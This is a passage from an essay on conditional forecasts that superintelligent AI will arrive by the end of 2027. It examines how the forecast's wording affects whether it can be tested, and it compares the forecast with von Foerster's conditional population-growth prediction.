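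The condition also affects how anyone could check the forecast. If companies slow down and no such AI appears in 2027, the forecast will be neither confirmed nor refuted. The word "substantial" also leaves room for dispute. If one company paused training for two months while its rivals carried on, people could argue about whether the condition still held. The August wording is stricter in one way, because a financial crash that stopped the building of data centres would break the condition by keeping AI from advancing as fast as it could. Under the November wording, the condition would still hold because the crash wasn't deliberate, and the forecast would have failed.

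The same forecasters don't want that condition to be met. They call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, and their main argument for both is that they expect little time to be left. If governments listen, the forecast will have helped prevent what it describes. It could also speed up those events by persuading a company or a country that it has to hurry.

Von Foerster and colleagues also attached a condition, writing under the title that population would approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". They wanted people to prevent this, and calculated that doing so would mean roughly halving the birth rate. IBTimes UK reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960, though the paper probably had little to do with the decline. The population is still growing, because people live longer and the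 birth rate took decades to fall, but it no longer follows the curve that led to infinity.

A conditional forecast leaves out much of what the decade might contain, because it describes a world in which alarm never leads to a treaty, a law or a pause that works. If an agreement delayed superintelligence from the end of 2027 until 2040, the decade before it would start in 2030, and its most important milestones might be inspections of data centres and votes on whether to continue.
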